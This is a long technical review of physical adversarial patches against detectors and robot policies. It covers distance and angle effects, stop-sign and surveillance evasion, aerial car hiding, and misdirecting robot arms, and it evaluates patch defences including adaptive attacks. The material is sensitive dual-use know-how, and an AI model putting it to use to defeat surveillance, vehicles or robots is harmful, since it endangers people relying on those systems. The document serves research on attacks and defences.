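Even with joint training, the patches still worked less well from the side. Huang and colleagues filmed ten videos for each patch, showing people turning through a full circle. The attack success rate was generally highest from the front and back and fell as the body turned sideways. They attribute the drop to less of the patch being visible and to the face, hands and feet being more prominent.

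None of these results isolates the benefit of adding rendered people to photographs, because the ablation did not include a patch made from photographs alone. It removed the realistic folds, the matching to the background and the random changes to the detector. The ASR on YOLOv2 was 87.45% with none of these techniques and 93.72% with all three. The published ASR for what appears to be the same patch on YOLOv2 varies by about as much between tests, from 86.80% to 93.72%.

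Much of the success of a patch made on Faster R-CNN against that detector came from badly placed boxes. The detector still reported a person in nearly every image. The patch's ASR was 99.57% when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.5 with the person, but 6.71% when an IoU of 0.1 was enough.

### Screens that change the pattern

An attacker using a screen can display a different pattern for each view, so no single pattern has to work for all of them. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues changed the pattern with the viewing angle. Chahe, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), changing the pattern as a vehicle moves. Lee and colleagues cite that study to support the view that an attack on vehicles needs a dynamic patch to stay effective as distance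 and angle change.

For a fixed patch, the best possible result is the lowest average loss that a single pattern can reach. A screen can use the best pattern for each view $t$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\min_{p}L(p,t)\Big]\;\leq\;\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(p,t)\big]$$

The left side applies to the screen and the right side to the fixed patch. The two sides are equal only if one pattern is best for almost every view. The screen's advantage grows as the near and far views conflict more.

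Unlike a printed patch, the screen needs power, enough brightness for its surroundings, and an estimate of where the camera is. If two cameras film it from different distances at the same moment, it must show one pattern that fools both, so the conflict between distances returns. Lee and colleagues consider screens impractical for most robot workspaces.

A screen that changes its pattern can succeed even if each pattern works only within a narrow range, so its success is poor evidence of the distances and angles at which a fixed pattern would work. Bagley and colleagues kept each pattern on their laboratory screen unchanged while they compared distances and angles, so their results do apply to fixed patches. A changing pattern is not always necessary, since the printed sheet of Cheng and colleagues covered a wide range of distances without one, although they did not test a screen to show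 how much better it would do.

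## Comparing driving, surveillance, aerial and manipulation tasks

The sheet that Cheng and colleagues printed had to work over a wide range of distances because street cameras film people both near and far away. The range can be narrower in other tasks. A camera on a robot's wrist stays within about a metre of the objects the robot handles, and a drone may hold one height for a whole flight. Tasks also differ in how much a single error matters. A car that misses a stop sign in one frame has another frame a fraction of a second later, whereas a survey aircraft may photograph a parked car only once.

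### Distance ratios

A patch's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest determines how much its image changes. Backing away from 25 to 80 cm shrinks the image to less than a third of its width, while climbing from 40 to 60 m shrinks it only to two thirds. A convenient unit is the doubling:

$$n=\log_2\frac{d_{\text{far}}}{d_{\text{near}}}$$

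Each doubling halves the patch's width and height in the image and leaves a quarter of its pixels.

The table compares one set of tests from each task. The road-sign tests come from Zhao and colleagues, the pedestrian tests from Cheng and colleagues, the aerial tests from Du, Chen and colleagues, and the robot tests, run in simulation, from Lee and colleagues. In the aerial tests, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tried to hide cars from a camera on a tall building and another on a drone.

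| Task | Distances | Farthest ÷ nearest | Doublings | Angles | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 25 to 80 cm at the start | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0 to 90° | The camera, steered by the network under attack |
| Road signs | 5 to 25 m | 5 | 2.3 | 0 to 60° | The car |
| Pedestrians | 3.5 to 41 m | 11.7 | 3.6 | Front only for the sheet; front, back and side for clothing | Nothing during a photograph |
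| Cars from above | 40 m or 60 m, with separate patches | 1 | 0 | No angle test | The car, in some tests |

The robot's ratio covers only its starting distances. In the real-robot trials, Lee and colleagues counted an approach as successful once the gripper came within 10 cm. Going from 80 to 10 cm would halve the distance three times, but the camera's distance changes by a smaller ratio because it sits some way behind the gripper's tip.

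The absolute size of the patch in the image also matters. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bottle 10 cm wide appears 400 pixels wide at 25 cm and 125 pixels wide at 80 cm. A patch 1.2 m wide on a car roof appears 20 pixels wide from 60 m. The robot's camera therefore records most of the pattern's detail throughout its working range, while the aerial camera records little of it.

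### Success rates that measure different things

It would be a mistake to rank the tasks by their published success rates, because the rates count different events.

| Task | Published result | What it counts | Does one bad frame matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 74% | People missed in separate photographs | Seldom, if one later detection raises the alarm |
| Road signs | 53% outdoors | Video frames in which the detector missed the sign | Seldom for a hiding attack, sometimes for an appearing attack |
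| Cars from above | 0.20 to 0.75 | Average detection score with the patch, divided by the score without it | Yes, if there is only one picture |
| Robot arm | 80.4% | Whole episodes that ended at the wrong object | Seldom, but each movement changes the next picture |

Suppose a surveillance program raises an alarm as soon as it detects anyone, and a patch hides its wearer in 74% of frames. If the frames were independent, the wearer would escape detection across ten frames only 5% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure lies between 5% and 74%. No such conversion is needed for the robot's 80.4%, which was measured at the end of an episode of up to 60 movements.

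The same reasoning makes gaps in a patch's range important. Cheng and colleagues' sheet was weakest at close range, so someone who carried it up to a camera would probably set off the alarm in the last few metres, while someone who crossed the street 15 to 28 m away might not. Both would be more likely to avoid the alarm if the program required several detections in a row.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

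A driverless car normally relies on a tracker, a program that links detections of an object from frame to frame, rather than acting on single detections. The tracker predicts where the object should appear next and looks for a detection there. If it finds none, it keeps the object for a while, so a short run of misses changes nothing. If the misses last too long, it drops the object and has to start again. A tracker can also prolong a miss, because many trackers wait for several detections before they accept a new object. A patch that suppresses most of the early detections therefore delays acceptance even if a few get through.

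Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether fooling the detector makes a car run a stop sign. They paired three published attacks, including those of Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, with four detectors, in five combinations. They stood the printed signs at the roadside and filmed them from the traffic lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this range into nine stretches, all but one 5 m long, and measured how often the detector found the sign in each. A simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and automatic steering and braking then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, while the program randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates.

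The attack success rate (ASR, here the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign), averaged over distance, ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car stopped in every run. With ten runs at each of three speeds, this result is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10% per combination.

Wang and colleagues explain that the tracker always detected the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance (about 15 m at 30 mph). For example, with Zhao and colleagues' patches, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

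The averages also make the attacks look stronger than they were. The 71.2% figure is for Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on YOLOv2, which had these detection rates:

| Distance | Sign found without stickers | Sign found with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

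The 71.2% figure is 100% minus the unweighted average of the nine detection rates. Five of the nine stretches lie beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 never found the sign even without stickers. The same calculation for the plain sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the stickers add less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, where the car has to decide whether to brake, the detector found the sign slightly more often with the stickers on. The patches of Zhao and colleagues have an ASR of 53.1% on YOLOv3, but the gain is only about 9 points.

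The experiment is weak evidence that tracking can cancel a strong attack, because the attacks were weak at the distances that mattered. The random deletions also favoured the car, because a tracker bridges scattered misses more easily than a long run. Real misses tend to come in runs, as they did in the videos of Zhao and colleagues.

The group then designed its own attack, SysAdv, which takes the car's braking and tracking into account, and reports that the attack raised the violation rate by around 70%. It also found that earlier attacks sampled the sign at sizes that did not match those in a real approach. Because apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, sampling evenly by pixel width favours near views. Over a range of 5 to 25 m, only a sixth of the samples would come from the farther half, beyond 15 m.

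To make a car run a stop sign, a hiding attack has to work from where the detector would first find the sign down to the braking distance. For YOLOv3 at 30 mph, that is roughly from 25 to 15 m, less than a factor of two. The patch must work almost continuously over this range. Success outside it doesn't help the attack, because at 5 m the car may already be braking, and at 40 m the detector may miss the sign even without a patch.

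### Commercial cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, tested cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five functions to test. They optimised each of the three attacks from the simulation study on two public detectors, making 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. All were transfer attacks, since the cars' own software is secret.

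The cars approached at 5 mph from about 50 m away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it was needed. Each combination had three runs.

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, they succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

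Three runs per combination can only reveal large effects. An attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, five times as long as at 25 mph, so its detector has five times as many chances to find the sign.

The researchers suspected that the cars also had a longer memory than a tracker's, which typically lasts no more than 3 seconds. They parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every test, three of the four cars stored the sign's type and location and cleared them only after passing that spot. The fourth car never retained the sign.

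With such a memory, one detection at any point in the approach is enough. Suppose the car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the others. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

A hiding attack has to succeed every time, whereas one success is enough for an appearing attack. If each had ten independent chances per approach and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack would work in about 0.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 99.9%. Even a 90% rate would hide the sign from the car in only 35% of approaches. Successes at neighbouring distances are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but the hiding attack would still work less often.

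Wang and colleagues found that, when measured this way, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded no more than 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. One design feature that had seemed to add more than 20 points added only about 1. The car's memory also weakens an earlier conclusion about distance. An appearing attack that stops working well beyond 15 m scores poorly when averaged over frames, but it could still put a false sign into that memory at close range.

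Memory cannot explain all the failures, though, because the attacks never fooled the car without it, and the only car they did fool had it. Poor transfer to the cars' own detectors may be at least as important.

In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that a car would usually make the right decision because it gets most frames right as it approaches a sign. The commercial tests support their optimism about hiding attacks, but the protection comes from a lasting memory of detected signs rather than from a majority of correct frames. Under a majority vote, an attack that works in 60% of frames succeeds. With a lasting memory, the same attack almost always fails if it tries to hide a sign, but almost always succeeds if it tries to create one.

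### A changing patch on another vehicle

A patch can target a traffic sign without being attached to it. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a seven-inch screen on the side of a small robot car and tried to make a second robot car's detector mistake a nearby traffic sign for a stop sign. Their loss rewarded a false box that overlapped the real sign, because a car might check the camera's detections against positions measured by its laser sensor.

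They divided the recorded positions of the patch and the sign into three groups, near, middle and far, and optimised a pattern for each. The screen switched between the three patterns as the cars moved. For comparison, they tested a single pattern on the same screen and a printed pattern. For each sign, the table gives the share of about 1,000 frames in which the detector reported a stop sign with confidence above 0.5.

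| Real sign | Switching patterns | One pattern on the screen | Printed pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching added 3 to 10 points. For every sign, the single pattern was at least three quarters as successful as the switching ones, so the conflict between near and far views seems modest here. The gap between screen and paper was much larger, and switching cannot explain it because neither of those patterns changed. Screen colours matter a great deal here. Chahe and colleagues used a small neural network to imitate how the camera recorded the screen, and without it the patches that worked in simulation never worked in reality.

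These rates are also per frame. A pattern that worked in 18% of frames might have no effect on a car that requires several detections in a row, but a single false detection might be enough if the car stores the signs it detects.

### Cars seen from above

An aerial camera's geometry is easier to handle than a car camera's because distance hardly varies within a picture. If a drone hovers at 60 m and points its camera straight down, a car 30 m to one side is 67 m from the camera, only 12% farther than a car directly below. The attacker's main problem is instead that the patch is always small.

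Du and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead photographs of cars and attacked it in two places. They photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. One type of patch was a 119 by 84 cm sheet on the roof of the car. The other was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around the car. They optimised a separate patch for each place, varying its size only around its true size in that scene.

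Instead of an ASR, Du and colleagues report the objectness score ratio (OSR). If $\bar s_{\text{patch}}$ is the car's average score over the frames of a video with the patch and $\bar s_{\text{plain}}$ its average over a video without it, then

$$\mathrm{OSR}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{patch}}}{\bar s_{\text{plain}}}$$

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. If the car's score starts at 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, an average ratio of 0.25 puts the score well below the threshold, while a ratio of 0.75 leaves it above. The table gives the results for two parked cars in sunlight.

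| Car | Street, roof patch | Street, strips on the ground | Car park, roof patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 | 0.509 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.748 | 0.746 |

The roof patch did better than the strips on both cars. In the shade it did about as well or better, with ratios of 0.255 and 0.197, and it still worked when the cars were moving (0.343 and 0.286). It was much weaker in the car park. Distance may not be the reason, because the camera, surroundings and pattern also changed, and a third car, blue and in the shade, had a ratio of 0.208 from the same 60 m. Each patch was filmed from only one height, so these results don't show the range of distances that a single aerial patch can cover.

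In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026), Woo and Lee returned to the same scenes with the same kind of detector and the same patch sizes, and added a version with strips on only two sides of the car. They also describe a physical test, but their results table credits Du and colleagues. Its score ratios are identical to the 2021 ones, and the frame counts add up to the same totals. The two sets of physical results are therefore best treated as one experiment reported twice.

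Their digital results are new. They pasted patches onto test photographs of the street and measured the average percentage by which each patch lowered the detector's score for a car, and the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which was 56.22% without a patch. A strong attack greatly reduces the score and results in a low mAP.

| Patch | Optimised without simulated weather | Optimised with simulated weather | Random pattern |
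|---|---|---|---|
| Roof: score reduction | 72.59% | 53.76% | 29.06% |
| Roof: mAP | 5.98% | 4.10% | 20.01% |
| Three strips: score reduction | 85.51% | 79.37% | 20.65% |
| Three strips: mAP | 7.46% | 4.93% | 27.28% |
| Two strips: score reduction | 67.43% | 66.46% | 15.66% |
| Two strips: mAP | 10.85% | 5.54% | 39.65% |

Woo and Lee conclude from the score reductions that the three strips work best digitally but the roof patch works best physically, and that adding rain, snow, fog and other weather to the optimisation does not help. They suggest that strips on the ground lose their effect when the car is slightly out of place, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. They also suspect that strong weather effects pull the optimisation in inconsistent directions.

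The mAP figures contradict both conclusions. By that measure, the roof patch was slightly stronger than the strips even in the digital test, and simulated weather made every design stronger. Adding weather to the test photographs had the same effect. The measures can disagree partly because lowering a score from 0.3 to 0.1 increases the average reduction but makes no difference to a car that the detector has already missed. The evidence for the roof patches' advantage outdoors comes from two cars, so the supposed reversal between digital and physical tests is far from certain.

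A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. A car seen from above is mostly roof, so covering the roof with anything hides much of what the detector relies on.

The penalty on rough texture had a much larger effect here than in the AdvScene tests. For the three strips, the score reduction was 33.18% without the penalty, about 80% with a moderate one and 47.19% with the strongest, which left an almost uniform colour. Smoothness matters more from the air, possibly because the strips take up only a small part of the image.

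Both papers present their results as relevant to satellite images, but 60 m is far below orbital height. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, the roof patch would be about four pixels long and three wide, which leaves little room for any shape.

### A detector that guides a gripper

The older way to guide a robot arm by camera is to have a detector find an object and pass its coordinates to a separate program, which decides how to move. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues attacked a system of this kind in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022). The industrial arm had a camera above its gripper and used a YOLOv3 detector to follow a card that a person held out. The control program closed the gripper on the card only when the card's coordinates had stayed the same for 2 seconds.

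That rule filters out single errors, because a false position has to persist for 2 seconds to have any effect. It also simplifies the geometry for the attacker, because the arm and the card are both still by the time the gripper closes, and the patch has to keep producing the false position from only one nearly constant view. Jia and colleagues varied the patch's size by only 20% in either direction during optimisation, and did not measure success at different distances.

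The researchers placed patches on the card and ran 40 trials. In 20 of them, the patch only had to mislead the detector about the card's position, and it succeeded 90% of the time. In the other 20, it had to make the gripper close on the person's hand, and it succeeded 25% of the time. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 70% to 97% and from 11% to 47%. When the second kind of patch failed to direct the gripper to the hand, the gripper still missed the card.

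The 2-second rule sometimes kept the gripper from closing even when the detector drew the right box around the card. Jia and colleagues think that the patch made the coordinates jump around too much and that communication delays added to the problem. A filter that prevents a wrong action can thus also prevent the right one, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the robot from working.

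### A policy that steers its own camera

A visuomotor policy has no separate detector and no list of coordinates to check. Each movement also determines the next image, and this closed loop can help or hinder the attacker.

Lee and colleagues compared two losses for the texture on their mustard bottle. The first rewarded any movement that differed from the policy's normal one and drew attention away from the soup can. The second rewarded movements towards the bottle. Both used the same coarse-to-fine schedule.

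| Aim of the texture | Robot went to the bottle | Robot failed to reach the can | Average change per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb the policy | 0.04% | 15.2% | 0.04 |
| Draw the robot to the bottle | 80.4% | 81.8% | 0.45 |

The 0.04% rate is one episode in 2,500. So low a rate is unsurprising, because there was no reason to expect the first texture to attract the robot. The failure rates in the second column are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by 67 percentage points.

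According to Lee and colleagues, whether the attack lasts depends on whether the textured bottle stays in view after the first errors. A texture that pushes the robot in an arbitrary direction may move the bottle out of view, and the policy then receives ordinary images again and recovers. A texture that pulls the robot towards the bottle keeps it in view and makes it larger in each new image, so the attack continues.

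The last column allows another explanation. The first loss was designed to change the robot's movements, but it changed them less than a tenth as much as the second did. The bottle may have been out of view for most of the episode, or the optimisation may have produced a weak texture. Measuring the change only in images that contain the bottle would distinguish these possibilities.

This feedback has no close counterpart in the other tasks. A stop sign patch doesn't steer the car towards itself, and a pedestrian's shirt doesn't affect where a fixed camera points. A robot can also correct a mistake until it reaches something, whereas a car that has passed a stop sign can't go back. The policy therefore has many chances to recover during a 60-movement episode, though a persistent attack can interfere just as often.

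The texture also worked on policies it was not made for. On three policies with different image-processing networks, the targeted attack success rate (T-ASR) was between 56.7% and 71.2%, compared with 79.1% on the original. With two wrist cameras instead of one, the rate was 63.3%. Dim light lowered the rate to 67.8%, while bright light, camera noise and a different background made little difference.

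All of these were relatively small networks trained to reach for an object. Vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with the camera images and also output movements, form the same kind of loop when they control a robot. But a success rate measured on a policy trained on one task does not predict the rate for a much larger model trained on many tasks.

### Trials on a real robot

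Lee and colleagues also printed their textures on a cube and a cylinder and tested them with a real robot arm. The robot had to reach a soup can in one setting and a cube-shaped object in the other. Each combination had 30 trials, using five gripper starting positions and six object positions. The table gives the T-ASR, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of trials.

| Robot's target | Adversarial object | Simulation | Real robot | 95% interval |
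|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 42% to 75% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 56% to 86% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 33% to 67% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 36% to 70% |

The intervals overlap too much to tell which object or setting is more vulnerable. Even the combined rates for the two settings, 67% and 52%, could differ by chance. Pooling all 120 trials gives 59%, with an interval of about 50% to 68%, while the simulated rates average 74%. The drop from simulation to reality is therefore probably genuine, and somewhat larger than the "slight" degradation Lee and colleagues describe. The intervals assume independent trials, but the same few positions recur in every combination, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

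The published results include no control trials in which the real robot encountered an ordinary object in place of the adversarial one, so some of the 60% to 77% of trials in which the robot failed to reach its target might have failed anyway. This problem affects the T-ASR less, because a working robot should rarely travel to the wrong object by accident.

The T-ASR was lower in harder conditions. In the two settings, it was 47% and 40% when someone moved the adversarial object during the approach, 43% and 37% when other objects covered 40% to 70% of it, and 37% and 33% under changing light from a monitor. Lee and colleagues did not sort the real trials by starting distance, so the advantage of distant starts that they found in simulation remains untested on a physical arm.

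## Defences when the patch may be near, far or oblique

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a detector or robot policy with no protection against patches. A defence can cover the patch before the detector processes the image, train the detector to tolerate patches, or check the detector's output against other information. How well each approach works depends on the patch's apparent size and angle, but published tests usually average over both.

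### Finding the patch and covering it

Segment and Complete (SAC), introduced in 2021, uses a small network to label every pixel as patch or not patch. A second step fills gaps by assuming the patch has a known shape, such as a square. SAC then paints the area black and passes the image to the detector. A square patch viewed from 60 degrees to one side appears half as wide as it is tall, so half of the completed square would cover the patch's surroundings.

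Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, turned YOLOv5 into a detector with a single class, "patch". They assumed that a patch's harmful features lie mostly in its fine texture. During training, they therefore made a sharpened copy of each image, $G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$, and penalised differences between the features $F$ that the network extracted from the two versions:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert F(x_i)-F(G(x_i))\big\rVert^2$$

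NAPGuard is an object detector, so it probably has the usual difficulty with small objects. The 50 cm patch from the earlier example is only about 4 pixels wide at 40 m once the detector has shrunk the frame. Wu and colleagues left tests in real scenes to future work.

Patch-agnostic defence (PAD) needs no training on patches. It marks areas that have little to do with their surroundings and differ in image quality from the rest of the picture. It then uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, to find their exact edges.

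Covering a patch leaves whatever is underneath hidden. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, defences located larger patches more accurately, but the detector still did worse on those images, possibly because a larger black area hides more of the person. This result doesn't directly show how distance affects the defences, because a person who walks towards the camera grows in the image along with the patch.

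### Smoothing strong gradients

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), from 2019, needs no trained network. It measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel $i$ and scales the result to a value $g_i$ between 0 and 1. It then divides the image into small overlapping windows and suppresses the pixels in any window $B$ whose average gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$x_i'=x_i\,(1-\lambda g_i)\quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}g_j>\tau$$

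The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the suppression, and the program limits $\lambda g_i$ to at most 1.

Because LGS averages gradients over each window, its ability to detect a patch depends on how many pixels the patch covers. Wu and colleagues tested it with windows 15 pixels wide and a threshold of 0.17. Even a patch with the strongest possible gradient at every pixel, on a plain background, must cover 17% of a window to exceed that threshold, so a square patch must be at least 6.2 pixels wide. The 50 cm patch in the earlier example is that wide out to about 27 m when seen head-on. At 60 degrees, it covers half as many pixels, and the limit falls to about 19 m. Real patches have weaker gradients, which shortens these distances, while a busy background can push a window over the threshold even without a patch.

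### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Researchers had tested these methods on different patches, detectors and images, so their results were hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* ran the same tests on 11 defences. The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted each into 1,000 photographs. For hiding attacks, every labelled person received a patch. The attacker had full access to the detector but, in the main test, did not take the defence into account.

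The table gives average precision for five of the defences, averaged over all 11 detectors. The last column is calculated from the others, as the average precision a defence regained under attack divided by the average precision the attack had removed. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct only ordinary images, so areas it reconstructs badly are likely to be patches.

| Defence | Under attack | Worst case | Without patches | Share of loss recovered |
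|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | n/a | 92.70% | n/a |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% | 49% |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% | 66% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% | 73% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% | 73% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% | 74% |

The three best defences performed almost equally well on average but had different drawbacks. NAPGuard hardly changed precision on images without patches, while NutNet lowered it by 3.3 points and LGS by 6.1. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car or a live camera. SAC was the fastest, and NutNet was among the faster methods.

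The researchers found that smoothing did too little against modern patches, which are already fairly smooth. They therefore used LGS only to locate the patch and then filled in the area as they did for the other defences, so the LGS result doesn't measure the effect of smoothing itself.

Detecting patches accurately did not guarantee a good defence. NAPGuard located patches best, but the attack success rate (ASR) was lowest with NutNet, which outlined patches with only average accuracy. A defence may need to cover only enough of a patch to stop it from working.

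Two of the 11 defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat them. One of them, ObjectSeeker, requires limits on the number and size of patches. If the size limit is in pixels, a patch coming closer to the camera will eventually exceed it. Defending YOLOv3 against a single patch, ObjectSeeker reached a precision of 69.16%, compared with 86.57% for PAD and 87.42% for NutNet, neither of which offers a guarantee.

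### Photographs at 3, 6 and 9 metres

For the physical test, the researchers printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, angles from −90 to 90 degrees and five light levels. The rise in precision under attack from 60% to 85%, mentioned earlier, therefore probably applies to 3 to 9 m, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 9 m. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

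This does not necessarily mean that patches are harder to find from the front, because patches usually work best head-on and the defences therefore had more damage to repair there. Calculating the share of the loss recovered at each angle and distance would separate the two effects. This requires photographs of the same people without patches, for the same reason that attack gain does.

The test is also small, with 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations, and changing the angle adds more, so the researchers could not have tried every patch in every condition. The farthest distance, 9 m, was only three times the nearest and well short of the 15 to 28 m at which the sheet made by Cheng and colleagues worked best.

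Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It found and covered the patches, but it often classified people as patches and covered them too, so the detector missed them. On digital images without patches, PAD lowered precision by only 1.3 points, so it can't have been covering many people there.

The way PAD works suggests a reason for the difference. PAD can detect a pasted patch by its image quality, because the patch has not gone through the same lens, lighting and image compression as the rest of the picture. A printed patch is photographed along with the person wearing it, so PAD has to rely more on whether an area differs from its surroundings, and a person standing in front of a wall also differs from the wall. The researchers reported the faulty masks but did not test this explanation. *Saliuitl* (2025),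 which proposes a rival defence, also describes PAD as having trouble balancing performance on attacked and clean images.

### Whether coarse shapes escape detection

A patch made for long range relies on coarse shapes, but many defences were built to find fine, noisy texture. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), for example, states that patches tend to be "highly textured" and bases its defence on this property. Such defences would therefore probably miss long-range patches.

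However, a defence measures texture in image pixels, so a pattern of large shapes on paper can become fine texture in the image when the patch is far away. If the 50 cm patch has six squares of colour along each side, each square is about 14 pixels wide at 2 m after resizing, and only about 14% of the patch's pixels lie at a boundary between colours. At 10 m, each square is about 3 pixels wide and the share rises to nearly 60%. With a threshold of 0.17, LGS would miss this patch at 2 m but might find it at 10 m if the colours contrast strongly. At very long range, LGS would miss it again because the patch would cover too little of a window.

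By this reasoning, a coarse patch escapes LGS most easily at close range, but a pattern made only for long range may not fool the detector there. The argument is stronger for a pattern whose coarse shapes work both near and far. The superpixel patches described earlier limit fine detail, but the 2025 evaluation did not include them.

Trained defences such as NAPGuard need a different test, because they can learn other signs of a patch. The evaluation offers indirect evidence from naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a dog. Wu and colleagues thought these were hard to find because their fine texture is similar to that of their surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports little difference in fine texture between naturalistic and noisy patches. It attributes the difficulty to naturalistic patches differing statistically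 from the patches the defences were trained on.

The published figures fit this explanation, although naturalistic patches are weak attacks and so leave a defence less precision to regain. Measured as a share of the precision lost from a patch-free score of 92.70%, NAPGuard recovered about 76% of the loss from T-SEA, a method that makes noisy patches, but only 13% of the loss from one naturalistic method. PAD, which doesn't learn from examples of patches, recovered 66% and 62% respectively. Unfamiliar patches therefore seem to be a problem mainly for defences that rely on training examples.

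The researchers retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third defence on their larger collection, which raised precision by an average of 15.09 points. SAC's score against AdvCloak, a pattern that was not in the training set, rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. These results also suggest that a long-range patch could escape a trained defence because it is unfamiliar, and that adding similar patches to the training set might solve the problem.

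One test did include a patch designed for several distances. The researchers recreated Zhao and colleagues' nested appearing attack, with "person" as the false object, and pasted the patch into images at widths of 30 to 80 pixels. They measured the precision of the false detections, so lower is better for the defence. On YOLOv2, precision fell from 35.43% to 0% with PAD or NutNet, 1.04% with NAPGuard, 3.13% with LGS and 18.23% with SAC.

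So designing a patch for several distances doesn't by itself get it past these defences. But this test used patches 30 to 80 pixels wide, and the 50 cm patch in the example would be that size only between about 2 and 6 m. The test therefore left out the longer distances that the outer part of a nested patch is designed for.

The direct test would be to make one patch for near views, one for distant views and one for both, then measure each defence against all three at every distance. The evaluation did not do this, and its 13 attack methods did not include the full-distance method of Cheng and colleagues. *ODDR*, a defence that looks for areas whose features are statistical outliers within the image, would be a useful addition because it does not depend on fine texture alone.

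### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while optimising the patch. If the defence is a network that gives a score $D$ for the presence of a patch, the attacker can add that score to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{hide}}(x_p)+\mu\,D(x_p)$$

The weight $\mu$ balances fooling the object detector against escaping the defence. The 2025 evaluation used this approach against NAPGuard. Against LGS, the evaluation rewarded smooth patches. PAD's outlining step gives the attacker no usable gradient, so the evaluation made the patch resemble its surroundings.

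SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained fairly robust. The researchers attribute PAD's robustness partly to the missing gradient. Another attacker might find a substitute for the gradient, so the failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. The researchers have a better argument for Zmask and Jedi, which search for unusually strong activity inside the detector and unusually disordered areas of the image, respectively. Suppressing these signs to evade the defences also made the patch less effective.

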